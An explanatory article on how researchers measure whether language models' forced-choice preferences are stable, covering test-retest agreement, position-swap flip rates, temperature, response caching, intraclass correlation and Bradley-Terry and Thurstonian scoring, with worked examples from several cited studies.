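# Test-retest agreement, position-swap flip rates and polarisation: measuring whether a language model's preferences are stable

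## How a language model is asked what it prefers

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue the text it receives. To find out what a model prefers, such as which requests it would choose to carry out, researchers mostly use forced-choice prompts, which show the model two options and require it to pick one. In this literature, "preference" means the pattern in the model's picks over many pairs, and the term does not imply that the model wants or feels anything.

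A pattern in a model's choices supports conclusions only if it is stable. Researchers check this with three numbers, all calculated from individual forced-choice trials. Test-retest agreement is how often the model makes the same choice when given the same prompt again. The position-swap flip rate is how often the chosen option changes when the order of the two options is swapped. Polarisation is how far the choice probabilities are from an even split.

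### One trial, from prompt to recorded answer

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured the preferences of two openly available models over a pool of 6,000 tasks. Take two tasks from that pool and call them x, the story task, and y, the energy task. A prompt for the pair could read:

> Choose one of these two tasks and complete it. Start your reply with the letter of the task you choose.
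>
> Task A: Write a story of a dog and a cat who become best friends.
>
> Task B: Name 3 different types of renewable energy.

Suppose the model replies "A" and then writes a story. The researcher's script reads the letter, looks up which task had that letter in this prompt, and records "x". The look-up is necessary because "A" stands for the story task here but for the energy task when their order is swapped.

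An option's letter is its label, and its position, first or second, is its slot. In the prompt above, the label A always goes with the first slot, so a leaning toward the letter "A" can't be distinguished from a leaning toward whatever comes first. To separate them, a researcher has to change the labels and keep the order the same. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried labels such as Red/Blue, 1/2 and X/Y on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and on its smaller version, and the preference rankings barely changed. This result does not generalise to every kind of question. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites work by Oh and Demberg in which moral judgements changed markedly when "Case 1" became "(A)".

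Gilg and colleagues looked for the same distinction inside a model, Gemma-3-27B. They ran a prompt with the tasks in one order, copied the model's internal state at the end of the user's message, and inserted it into a run with the order reversed. This switched the choice in about 84% of cases. It still did so in about 75% when they renamed the labels from Task A and Task B to Task 1 and Task 2, so most of the effect did not depend on the letter. When they put two unrelated tasks into the receiving prompt, the figure fell to about 31%. That remaining effect reflects place or letter, since the original tasks were no longer options.

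The trial above measures a revealed preference, because the model must carry out the task it picks. If the prompt only asked which task the model would choose, and the exchange ended with the letter, the result would be a stated preference. Mazeika and colleagues mostly collect stated preferences. Much of their material allows nothing else, because a model can't carry out an option such as an asteroid striking the Earth. Gilg and colleagues have the model choose which task to complete, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) does the same with twenty models. Some authors call any choice between two options a "revealed preference", even if the exchange ends with a letter, so it is worth checking in each study whether the model had to do anything after answering.

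### Three ways to read the choice

At each step, a model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. Researchers can therefore record either the answer letter the model draws or the probability it assigns to each letter.

The simplest method is sampling, which means sending the same prompt several times and counting the answers. Mazeika and colleagues send each prompt ten times in most of their experiments. Sampling works with any model, including those available only through a paid interface, but it gives a coarse estimate. A model that picks the story task with probability 0.9 will pick it all ten times in about 35% of such runs (0.9 to the tenth power), and its preference will then look absolute.

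Where the provider exposes token probabilities, one call can replace the ten. The researcher reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply and rescales them to sum to one. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, measure task choices this way, with both orders of each pair. If "A" has probability 0.63 and "B" has 0.07, the rescaled figure for "A" is 0.90. The other 0.30 of the original probability belongs to replies that begin with neither letter, such as a refusal or a polite preamble. The larger that share, the less the rescaled figure reflects how the model would usually respond.

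A third method lets the model write out some reasoning first, and a program then parses the final answer from the text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) allow up to 768 tokens of reasoning before the model chooses A or B. They argue that a single-token reply gives the model no room to engage with the situation in the prompt, though they found the same qualitative patterns when they reran their experiments with single-token answers. Parsing fails when a reply contains no usable choice, and Gilg and colleagues excluded 0.7% of trials in one experiment for this reason. That share is too small to matter much, but a model that often refuses harmful tasks can lose many more trials. The result then depends on whether the researcher drops the refusals or counts them against the refused task.

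The three methods need not agree even on the same model. If r stands for a piece of reasoning text, the choice probability after reasoning is

P(x) = Σ P(r) · P(x | r),

an average over all the texts the model might write. The first-token reading is the probability before any of that text exists. Nothing forces the two to be equal, so a stability figure belongs to a model together with a way of reading it.

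### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. Developers let the model draw its tokens at random, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. If a and b are the model's scores for the tokens "A" and "B", and only those two are in play, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)).

With a score gap of 1, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, however small the gap is. At temperature zero, the model's answers are therefore as consistent for a near-tie as for a strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues used temperature 1 for most of their experiments and also tested others. The average scores they fitted to the options correlated above 0.99 across temperatures, and the number of samples per prompt mattered more than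 the temperature.

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers either. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. That order can change with the hardware and with the other requests a server processes in the same batch. The differences are tiny and can change the answer only when the two scores are nearly equal.

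Reasoning text is another source of variation between runs. Two runs may differ in an early word, then consider different aspects of the tasks and end with different choices. In each run the final letter can be nearly certain given the text before it, so the randomness comes from the reasoning.

The last source is a change in the model itself. Companies revise models without renaming them, and Lin lists "silent provider updates" among the common reasons a study cannot be replicated. He asks researchers to record the provider, the model version, the query date and the temperature. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a disagreement between March and June comes from one unstable model or two different models.

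### Two orders, two probabilities

Because an option's position can influence the answer, careful studies run each pair in both orders. Let p1 be the probability that the model picks x when x is listed first, and p2 the probability that it picks x when x is listed second. In the running example, p1 is the share of "A" answers to the prompt above, and p2 is the share of "B" answers when the story task is listed second.

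Suppose a researcher sends each version ten times. With the story task first, the model answers "A" nine times, so p1 = 0.9. With the story task second, it answers "B" six times, so p2 = 0.6. The order-averaged choice probability is

m = (p1 + p2) / 2 = (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75.

One can read these numbers as a preference of 0.75 for the story task plus a bias of 0.15 toward the first slot. The bias raises p1 and lowers p2 by the same amount, so it cancels in the average. The cancellation is exact only if the bias adds a fixed amount to the probability. If it instead adds a fixed amount to the gap between the model's internal scores for the two tasks, the underlying preference in this example is about 0.79. With ten answers per order, m also has a large standard error, about 0.09.

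Some studies estimate only one of p1 and p2 for each pair. When Gilg and colleagues collected choices to score their tasks, they showed each pair in only one order, chosen at random. This takes half as many queries as showing both orders, and over thousands of pairs no task benefits from its position on average. But the data don't show how much position affects the choice within any given pair.

### From choices to scores

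Single pairs are rarely the end product. Researchers usually want a ranking, and for that they fit a utility model, which gives every option one score and predicts choices from the differences between scores. The simplest is the Bradley-Terry model. With scores u(x) and u(y), it puts the probability of choosing x over y at

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

For the story task at m = 0.75, the odds are 3 to 1, a score gap of about 1.10. If the energy task in turn beats a third task z by 3 to 1, the gaps add up to 2.20, so the story task should beat z by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. A researcher can test that prediction on new choices between the story task and z. If such predictions keep failing, no single set of scores describes the language model's choices.

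Mazeika and colleagues use a close relative, the Thurstonian model. Here the utility of an option is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The extra parameter allows some options to be noisier than others. A gap of 0.67 between the means gives a probability of 0.75 if the two variances sum to 1, and only 0.63 if they sum to 4.

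Their protocol has become a template for later work, including Gilg and colleagues' study and part of Trhlik and colleagues'. It uses 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They show the model two of these, presented as observations about the world, and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may answer only "A" or "B". They present each pair ten times in each order and pool the twenty answers, because they interpret answering "A" in both orders as indifference. They tested 23 models, all of them now old, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

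Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and collecting twenty answers to each would take about 2.5 million calls per language model, so the authors query only a selection. They start with a random set of pairs and fit the Thurstonian model. They then query new pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, refit, and repeat. This ranks the outcomes efficiently, but it oversamples close calls, where answers vary most. A flip rate or an agreement rate from these pairs would therefore probably look worse than one from pairs drawn at random. To judge the fit, the authors compare the Thurstonian model's predictions with held-out choices, and they take good prediction as evidence that the preferences are coherent.

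### Reliability, validity and what depends on them

Psychologists have long distinguished reliability, whether a measurement repeats, from validity, whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Lin counts agreement between repeated administrations and between differently worded versions of the same question as reliability. Validity requires further evidence about the content of the questions, how the answers come about, and how the scores relate to other things. A model that always answers "A" is perfectly repeatable on any one prompt, but its answers reveal nothing about its preferences on stories or renewable energy. Lin also cites a finding by Sühr and colleagues that models endorse both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Each answer might well repeat on every trial, but together they would still not be a valid measure of personality.

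The stability of a model's preferences bears closely on the central question of AI welfare research, which is whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight. Gilg and colleagues note that something whose life can go well or badly seems to require broadly consistent preferences. Anthropic already acts on measurements of preferences. When it explained why it lets models end some distressing conversations, it cited the self-reported and behavioural preferences of its model Claude Opus 4, including a consistent aversion to harmful tasks. The contents list of its 2026 report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, also includes a section on task preferences.

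Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, read the scores as signs of what a model might do with more autonomy. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fitted a curve of the form U = a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then solved for the numbers of lives with equal utility. Solving for N involves an exponential, which magnifies any instability in the underlying choices. If a is 0.5, an error of 0.2 in a utility changes the number of lives by about half.

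Developers use the same trial when a language model acts as a judge, reading two answers to a question and picking the better one. These verdicts feed into public rankings and into the training of new models. A judge that favours the first slot may pick an answer because of its position. Developers can check a judge on questions with a known correct answer, but they have no answer key for whether a model prefers the story task to the energy task.

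## Test-retest agreement: asking the same question again

Test-retest agreement is the share of prompts that get the same choice when a researcher sends them again unchanged. Retest disagreement, D, is one minus the agreement.

Researchers also use the term "retest reliability" when they compare whole rankings or sets of ratings. A study that turns thousands of choices into a ranking can repeat the procedure and correlate the two rankings. For ratings, say from 1 to 5, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the things rated rather than between repeats. A model can do well on one of these statistics and badly on another, so the claim that a model is "reliable" means little unless the reader knows which statistic was used.

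### One pair, asked twice

Suppose the model picks option x with probability p on a given prompt, and each call is independent of the others. Two calls disagree if the model picks x and then y, which has probability p(1 − p), or y and then x, which has the same probability. So

D = 2p(1 − p).

| p | Retest disagreement D | Test-retest agreement | Chance that ten calls all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
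| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 90% |

Chance agreement is 50%, because two tosses of a fair coin match half the time. Agreement rises slowly at first as a preference gets stronger. A model that picks the story task seven times out of ten has a clear lean, but its agreement is only 58%. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.5 shows how far agreement is above chance, so 0.58 becomes 0.16 and 0.82 becomes 0.64.

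Each order of the options is a separate prompt with its own probability p. In the running example, the model picks the story task with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The disagreement D is 0.18 for the first order and 0.48 for the second, with a mean of 0.33. If the researcher pools the answers from both orders before calculating D, p becomes 0.75 and D becomes 0.375, which is too high because it counts the effect of the order as noise between repeats.

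With n calls on one prompt, k of which pick x, the natural estimate of D is the share of all pairs of calls that disagree, 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)). If nine of ten calls pick x, the estimate is 0.20. Two calls per prompt are enough if there are many prompts. With 400 prompts and a true D of 0.18, the standard error is about 0.02. Estimating p for a single pair takes far more calls per prompt. A 95% margin of ±0.1 needs about 35 calls if p is 0.9 and about 96 if p is 0.5. Lin recommends choosing such a margin in advance and sampling until the estimate reaches it. He also advises starting a new session for every run and avoiding chat websites, where a memory feature can carry over earlier answers.

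Average agreement over many pairs doesn't show how the noise is distributed among them. A model would average 82% agreement if it picked its preferred option 90% of the time on every pair, or if it always picked the same option on 64% of the pairs and chose at random with equal odds on the rest.

### Why temperature zero makes the test nearly empty

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, August 2026) examined whether language models prefer films that critics admire or those that sell tickets. Jee and Shaw used 200 films and eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. In each prompt, they named two films with their years, asked "Which of these two films do you prefer?", and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

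Before looking at the preferences, the study checked whether the models repeated their answers. It showed each model a sample of film pairs, ten times per pair, at temperature 0. The criterion, set in advance, was a mean consistency of at least 0.95. All eight models passed, scoring from 0.959 to 1.000. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-Plus and Qwen2.5-Turbo never varied their answer to a pair in 400 calls, ten for each of 40 pairs.

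"Consistency" in this study is the share of the ten answers that match the majority answer, a more generous measure than test-retest agreement. If a model splits nine to one, its consistency is 0.90, but two answers picked at random agree only 80% of the time. The lowest consistency score, 0.959, corresponds to agreement of roughly 0.92 to 0.95, depending on how the minority answers were spread over the film pairs. Jee and Shaw describe 0.5 as the chance level, but ten tosses of a fair coin have an average majority share of 0.62. They don't specify in the main text whether the two films kept the same order across the ten repeats.

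The bigger problem is the temperature setting of 0, at which a near-tie repeats as reliably as a strong preference. In the formula, this setting replaces every p above 0.5 with 1, so D drops to zero whatever the model's underlying probabilities were. Passing the 0.95 criterion therefore gives very little information about how strong the film preferences are.

But temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repetition either. Five of Jee and Shaw's eight models still gave varying answers, mostly when comparing films with similar fitted scores, as one would expect from rounding differences. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of language models, describe text generated by always taking the likeliest token as deterministic, but that is true only of the mathematics. Lin regards silent model updates, another cause of varying answers, as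 the greatest threat to replication. Some providers also don't let researchers set the temperature. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit of language models as survey respondents, report that they had to run Claude Opus 4.7 at the provider's default because it no longer supports the temperature setting.

A more informative test uses the temperature at which people normally run the model. If the provider exposes token probabilities, the researcher can skip the repeats and calculate 2p(1 − p) from a single reading. This leaves out variation from reasoning text or from changes in the provider's systems.

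### Cached replies

The formula for D assumes that the model generates a new answer on every call. Response caching can break this assumption without the researcher noticing, because the system returns a stored reply whenever it receives an identical request, and the retest then compares an answer with a copy of itself. Lin distinguishes this from prompt caching, which is harmless here because the provider saves only its processing of the input and still generates a new reply.

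If a share c of the repeat calls return a stored reply, the observed disagreement is

D(observed) = (1 − c) · 2p(1 − p).

With p at 0.7 and half of the repeats cached, agreement rises from 0.58 to 0.79, although the model hasn't changed. Lin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not cache responses at the time, but that researchers' own pipelines, or proxy services between the researchers and the model, may do so. He suggests turning caching off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. The identifier makes the prompts slightly different from one another.

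The software in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit stores every reply on disk under a code computed from the call's content, so an interrupted experiment can resume without paying for the same calls again. For their retest, they gave each call a new sampling seed, the number that starts the random draw. Otherwise the software could have returned the same stored answer 20 times.

### How a ranking can repeat when single choices don't

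A ranking averages over many choices, so much of the noise cancels. Suppose one film wins 60% of its comparisons and another wins 40%, whoever the opponent is. For either film, asking for the same comparison twice gives the same answer 52% of the time, barely more than chance. But if each film takes part in 40 comparisons, the better film wins 24 on average and the weaker one 16, with a standard deviation of about 3 for each. The better film then ranks higher in roughly 96% of runs.

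Jee and Shaw ran the whole procedure five times per model. Each run had 4,000 comparisons, and a film appeared in 40 of them on average. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to each run and calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They required a mean correlation above 0.80. All eight models met this criterion too, with means from 0.831 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.925 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

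If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 18% of film pairs change places between two runs even at a correlation of 0.83, and about 12% do at 0.925. The correlation also depends on which films are on the list. This list runs from *The Godfather* to *The Angry Birds Movie*, and it is easy to put such different films in the same order twice. A list of twenty acclaimed films would have a lower correlation with the same noise.

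Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated every choice in the ten-repeat check but had the least stable ranking. GPT-5.4 Nano had the most stable ranking but wasn't among the three models that repeated every choice. Noise between identical calls is therefore a poor explanation for Haiku's result. Jee and Shaw also randomised the order of the two films on every query, so any effect of order would add to the differences between runs. Their procedure chose many of the pairs based on earlier results, first matching films with similar scores and then concentrating on the upper part of the ranking, so each run compared somewhat different pairs. If one score per film doesn't fully describe a model's choices, a film's rank will depend on which films it was compared with. Jee and Shaw read the correlations as evidence that this way of choosing pairs converges on stable estimates. That seems fair for the broad ranking,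 but they didn't separate the effect of which films were paired from the effect of the order in which each pair was shown.

### Ratings and the intraclass correlation

For ratings, exact agreement is too strict a standard, since a 4 followed by a 5 is a smaller change than a 1 followed by a 5. The ICC takes the size of the change into account:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within)),

where σ²(between) is the variance of the true averages of the rated things and σ²(within) is the variance of repeated ratings of the same thing. With k repeats each, researchers estimate the simplest version, ICC(1), as

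ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) · MSW).

MSW is the average variance among repeated ratings of the same thing, and MSB is k times the variance of the things' average ratings. An ICC of 1 means repeats are identical, and an ICC near 0 means repeats of one thing differ as much as ratings of different things.

In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, also from August 2026, the "things" are simulated people. They gave 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, role and sector, and had the models answer as those employees on a 68-item questionnaire about work. They could then compare the models' answers with those of 263 actual employees. For the retest, each model completed the questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 profiles.

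The ICC ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87. The human reference value is 0.78, pooled from published retest studies, and 22 of the 30 models with listed scores reached it. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano (0.56) and GPT-5.4 mini (0.67), were among the least repeatable. But smaller models were not always less repeatable, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.91 and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.73.

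Models that gave repeatable answers did not necessarily answer like the employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also gave each model a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on how closely the simulated data matched the human data in distributions, correlations and group differences. Some of the models compare as follows.

| Model | ICC over 20 repeats | Similarity to human data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
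| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest similarity score of all 37 models. It and GPT-5.4 were among five models that exaggerated the link from attitudes toward change, through engagement with work, to performance. In these models, the link was four to seven times as strong as among the employees. A model that makes the same error every time can still have a high ICC.

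The ICC also depends on how different the profiles are. If the simulated employees' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and repeats have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC is 0.86. If the standard deviation of the averages is only 0.2, the same noise lowers the ICC to 0.50. Comparing the ICCs of two studies that used different profiles is therefore risky.

### What a human retest measures

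Most models in the audit look at least as reliable as people when compared with the human reference of 0.78, but the human and model retests differ. A person who answers a questionnaire again after some days may have changed their mind, which lowers the agreement, or may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which raises it. A model asked again in a fresh call has no memory of the previous call, and nothing has happened to it in between. Lin therefore argues that retesting such a model measures the variance of its responses to a given input, whereas retesting a person usually assesses whether a trait is stable over time.

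Bang, Kim and Min (2026) address this difference in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. One of their human benchmarks is a survey in which 622 Americans rated 14 statements on political issues, most of them a second time ten days later. They treat the correlation between the two rounds as a lower bound on human reliability, because real changes of opinion also lower it. For the models, they calculate the equivalent figure from the answer probabilities, as the share of the variance that lies between simulated people.

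Simulated people in such studies tend to follow their party too closely, so researchers often add variety by raising the temperature, asking for diverse answers or writing life stories for them. Bang and colleagues found that, with one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, these methods reduced reliability to 33–59% of the human level. A simulated survey repeated after ten days would show about twice as much change of opinion as the real one.

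Their own method counters this by raising each answer probability to a power and rescaling, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature. At the setting they chose, a 60:40 split between two answers becomes about 94:6, and D falls from 0.48 to 0.12. Researchers can therefore raise a model's retest figure as far as they like without changing the model's scores for the answers. But if the simulated people are poor to begin with, the adjustment makes them less accurate in other ways. When Bang and colleagues applied it to ordinary simulated people until they were about as reliable as humans, the error in the correlations between their answers rose from 1.46–1.87 to 2.24–2.54. Two human samples differ by 1.10 on the same scale.

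A better human comparison for forced choices is an experiment on risky choice in which people choose between two gambles and see the same pair again later in the session. The share of choices they reverse is directly comparable to D, whereas a correlation between opinion ratings is not. Their tastes have little time to change, but they may remember a pair or grow tired, so the comparison isn't exact. Jee and Shaw collected no human choices, so their study can't show whether people would repeat their film preferences more or less often than the models did.

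### Retests over months

Repeating a question within minutes can't show whether a model's answers survive an update. In an early study now of historical interest, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's then widely used GPT-3.5-Turbo a standard 44-item personality questionnaire. A later revision reports scores collected at temperature 0 every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024, during which OpenAI replaced one version of the model with another.

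Huang and colleagues found no differences in the average scores that they could attribute to the update, and concluded that the model's test-retest reliability was satisfactory. Each of the five trait scores averages eight to ten items, so individual answers could have changed in opposite directions without changing the scores much. Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that any difference must be small. Even so, the study tested stability over calendar time, which neither Jee and Shaw's ten repeats nor Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's twenty were designed to do. One model update in 2023 is little basis for predicting how an update would affect the preferences of a 2026 model.

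### The model that always answers "A"

A model that always answers "A" has a D of zero, the best possible result. A model that ignores the options and answers "A" 90% of the time has an agreement of 82%, the same as a model that picks its favourite task 90% of the time.

The other statistics offer some protection. A model that gives every simulated employee the same rating has no variance between employees, so its ICC can't be high. If a study randomises the order of the options on every query, a model that always answers "A" chooses films at random, and its rankings from two runs will be nearly unrelated. The correlations above 0.8 in Jee and Shaw's study therefore show that none of their eight models chose purely by letter. If each pair instead appeared in the same order in every run, a model that always answered "A" would produce an identical ranking every time.

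When an identical prompt is repeated, each option keeps the same label and position. Agreement between the answers therefore cannot show whether the model chose an option for its content, its label or its position, however many times the prompt is repeated.

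## Position-swap flip rate: exchanging the two options

Researchers test whether a model picks an option for its content or its position by presenting each pair in both orders. The position-swap flip rate, F, is the share of pairs in which the model chooses a different option after the swap.

### Counting a flip

The researcher's script has to convert each letter to the option it stands for before comparing the two answers. Suppose the story task comes first in one prompt and second in the other. If the model answers "A" both times, it has chosen the story task and then the energy task, which counts as a flip. If it answers "A" and then "B", it has chosen the story task twice, which does not. A script that compares the letters directly gets both cases wrong. For a model that always answers "A", it would report a flip rate of 0% when the true rate is 100%.

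With p1 and p2 as before (the probability of picking x when x comes first and when x comes second), and with two independent calls, a flip can happen in two ways. The model can pick the first slot both times, which has probability p1(1 − p2), or the second slot both times, which has probability (1 − p1)p2. So

F = p1(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)p2.

In the running example, p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.6, so the flip rate is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. The model changes its choice in 42% of swaps even though it prefers the story task in both orders.

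| Behaviour | p1 | p2 | Flip rate F | p1 − p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the story task | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the story task 90% of the time in either order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Running example | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Picks the first slot 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Always picks the first slot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
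| Always picks the second slot | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A model that ignores the order has p1 = p2 = p, so its flip rate is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A true rate above 50% therefore proves that the order affects the choices. A rate below 50% can come from the order, ordinary variation between calls, or both, and a retest is needed to tell which.

Each swap gives either a flip or no flip, so estimating F takes many pairs or many calls. With one call per order on 100 pairs and a true F of 0.42, the standard error is about 0.05. With ten answers per order for one pair, the best estimate compares every answer from one order with every answer from the other. If the model chooses the story nine times out of ten in the first order and six times out of ten in the second, 9 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 42 of the 100 comparisons are mismatches, so the estimate of F is 0.42.

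### How many calls, and how many orders

Some researchers take several answers per order and compare only the majority choices, which changes the flip rate, sometimes by a lot. With nine answers per order, the majority choice in the running example is the story task almost every time when that task comes first, and about 73% of the time when it comes second. The flip rate falls from 42% to 27%. It would approach zero as the number of answers grew, because the story task is the more likely choice in both orders.

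Taking the majority of several answers can also raise the flip rate. If p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.4, single answers flip in 52% of swaps and majorities of nine flip in 61%, and the rate approaches 100% as more answers go into each majority. The flip rate between majorities shows how often the model's more likely option changes with the order, while the rate between single answers also includes variation from call to call. Setting the temperature to 0 has much the same effect as taking a very large majority, because the model then gives its most likely answer in each order.

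The flip rate also depends on how many orders are tested. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) tested four small models on multiple-choice knowledge questions, almost all with four options. It rotated the options until each had been in every position, mapped the letters back to the options, and counted a question as flipped unless the model chose the same option in every arrangement. This is much stricter than a single swap. A model that guesses at random flips on 98% of questions with four options and four arrangements, but on 50% of pairs with one swap. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time, whatever the arrangement, flips on about 34% of questions with four arrangements and 18% of pairs with two. A 30% flip rate from a four-option test is therefore not equivalent to a 30% flip rate from a forced choice between two options.

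### Ties, refusals and the denominator

Some prompts also let the model call a tie, and papers differ on how to count a change between a winner and a tie. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs in both orders. It names the same winner twice in 40 pairs and reverses the winner in 20. In another 20 it names a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other, and in the last 20 it calls a tie both times. These answers can give four different flip rates, depending on how the researcher treats ties.

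| What counts as a flip | Denominator | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed winner | All 100 pairs | 20% |
| Reversed winner | The 60 pairs with a winner in both orders | 33% |
| Any change | All 100 pairs | 40% |
| Any change | The 80 pairs with a winner in at least one order | 50% |

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) count any change in a model's judgement as a flip and report flips as a share of all pairs. They had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compare two versions of a chatbot's reply that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared. Each model answered six questions about the two versions, such as which read more smoothly and which it preferred overall, with A, B or Tie. A model was consistent if its answer switched between A and B when the versions were swapped, or stayed a tie. The models were inconsistent in 31.4% of comparisons on average,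 and the best model in 24.4%.

The prompt told the models to choose Tie whenever they were unsure. A swap can therefore move a model from a slight preference to a tie without reversing its opinion, and under Ai and colleagues' rule this counts the same as a full reversal. Guessing also produces a higher error rate with three answers than with two, since a model that picks A, B or Tie at random with equal odds fails in two thirds of comparisons. The average error was 33.9% when the advertisement had no label and 28.9% when it was labelled "Sponsored", although the pairs of positions were the same. The flip rate therefore depends on the materials, even for a fixed set of models.

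Counting only decisive pairs, those in which the model names a winner, avoids the border problem. In April, Lech Mazur (2026) released a benchmark that does this. Models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. At launch, the median model flipped in 45% of decisive pairs, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 66%. That is well above the 50% limit for a model that ignores order, so GPT-5.4's verdicts must have depended on which version came first. The median is weaker evidence of order dependence, because two light edits of one story may be almost equally good, and a model with no preference for either position would then also flip nearly half the time.

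A flip rate over decisive pairs should be reported with its coverage, the share of all pairs that were decisive. In the example of 100 pairs, coverage is 60%. A more cautious judge might name a winner in both orders for only 40 pairs and reverse four of them. Its flip rate would be 10%, but it would give no decisive result for the other 60 pairs. Without the coverage figure, that judge looks much better than one that decides every pair and flips on 20% of them.

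Judging stories also differs from stating a preference. A judge estimates which text is better by some standard and can be wrong, but there is no standard outside the choice itself when a model chooses which task to carry out. Mazur's figures show how strongly order can affect a forced choice between similar texts, but they don't predict how often the same models would flip when choosing between writing a story and naming types of renewable energy.

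Refusals cause the same difficulty as ties. A model may refuse when a harmful task comes first, then pick the harmless task when the order is swapped. Researchers may drop the pair, count it as a flip, or treat the refusal as a choice of the harmless task, which means no flip. In a set with many harmful tasks, this decision alone can move F by several points.

### Flips that cancel in the position bias

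Position bias is a net tendency to pick one slot. The two terms of the flip formula show how it relates to F. Call the probability of a flip toward the first slot f1 = p1(1 − p2), and the probability of a flip toward the second slot f2 = (1 − p1)p2. Then

F = f1 + f2 and b = f1 − f2 = p1 − p2,

where b is the position bias. It runs from −1, for a model that always picks the second slot, to 1, for a model that always picks the first. In the running example b is 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.30, twice the shift of 0.15 that the order gave to each choice probability.

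The flip rate F can be high even when the position bias b is zero, because over many pairs, flips toward the first slot and flips toward the second add up in F but cancel in b. Suppose a model always picks the first slot when both tasks are about mathematics and the second when both are about fiction. In a set with equal numbers of these two kinds of pair, b is zero and F is 100%. The bias can't exceed the flip rate, however, because f1 − f2 can never be larger than f1 + f2.

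Researchers who study models as judges made this distinction early. *Judging the Judges* (2024) has separate measures for repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness. A judge is position consistent on a pair if it prefers the same answer after the swap, so the share of consistent pairs is one minus the flip rate.

Hanna and Feng found that the flip rate and the imbalance between positions vary separately in real models. They measure the imbalance with RStd. To calculate it, they group questions by the position of the correct answer, find the model's accuracy in each group, and take the standard deviation of those accuracies. If a model is right 67%, 61%, 56% and 52% of the time for the four positions, RStd is 5.6 percentage points. If it is equally accurate for all four, RStd is zero, however often its answers to individual questions flip.

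They used 1,140 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and ran the models at temperature 0. Some of their results:

| Model and method | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answer | 54.7% | 5.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 53.3% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-stage | 49.4% | 8.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct answer | 22.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 20.3% | 2.02 |
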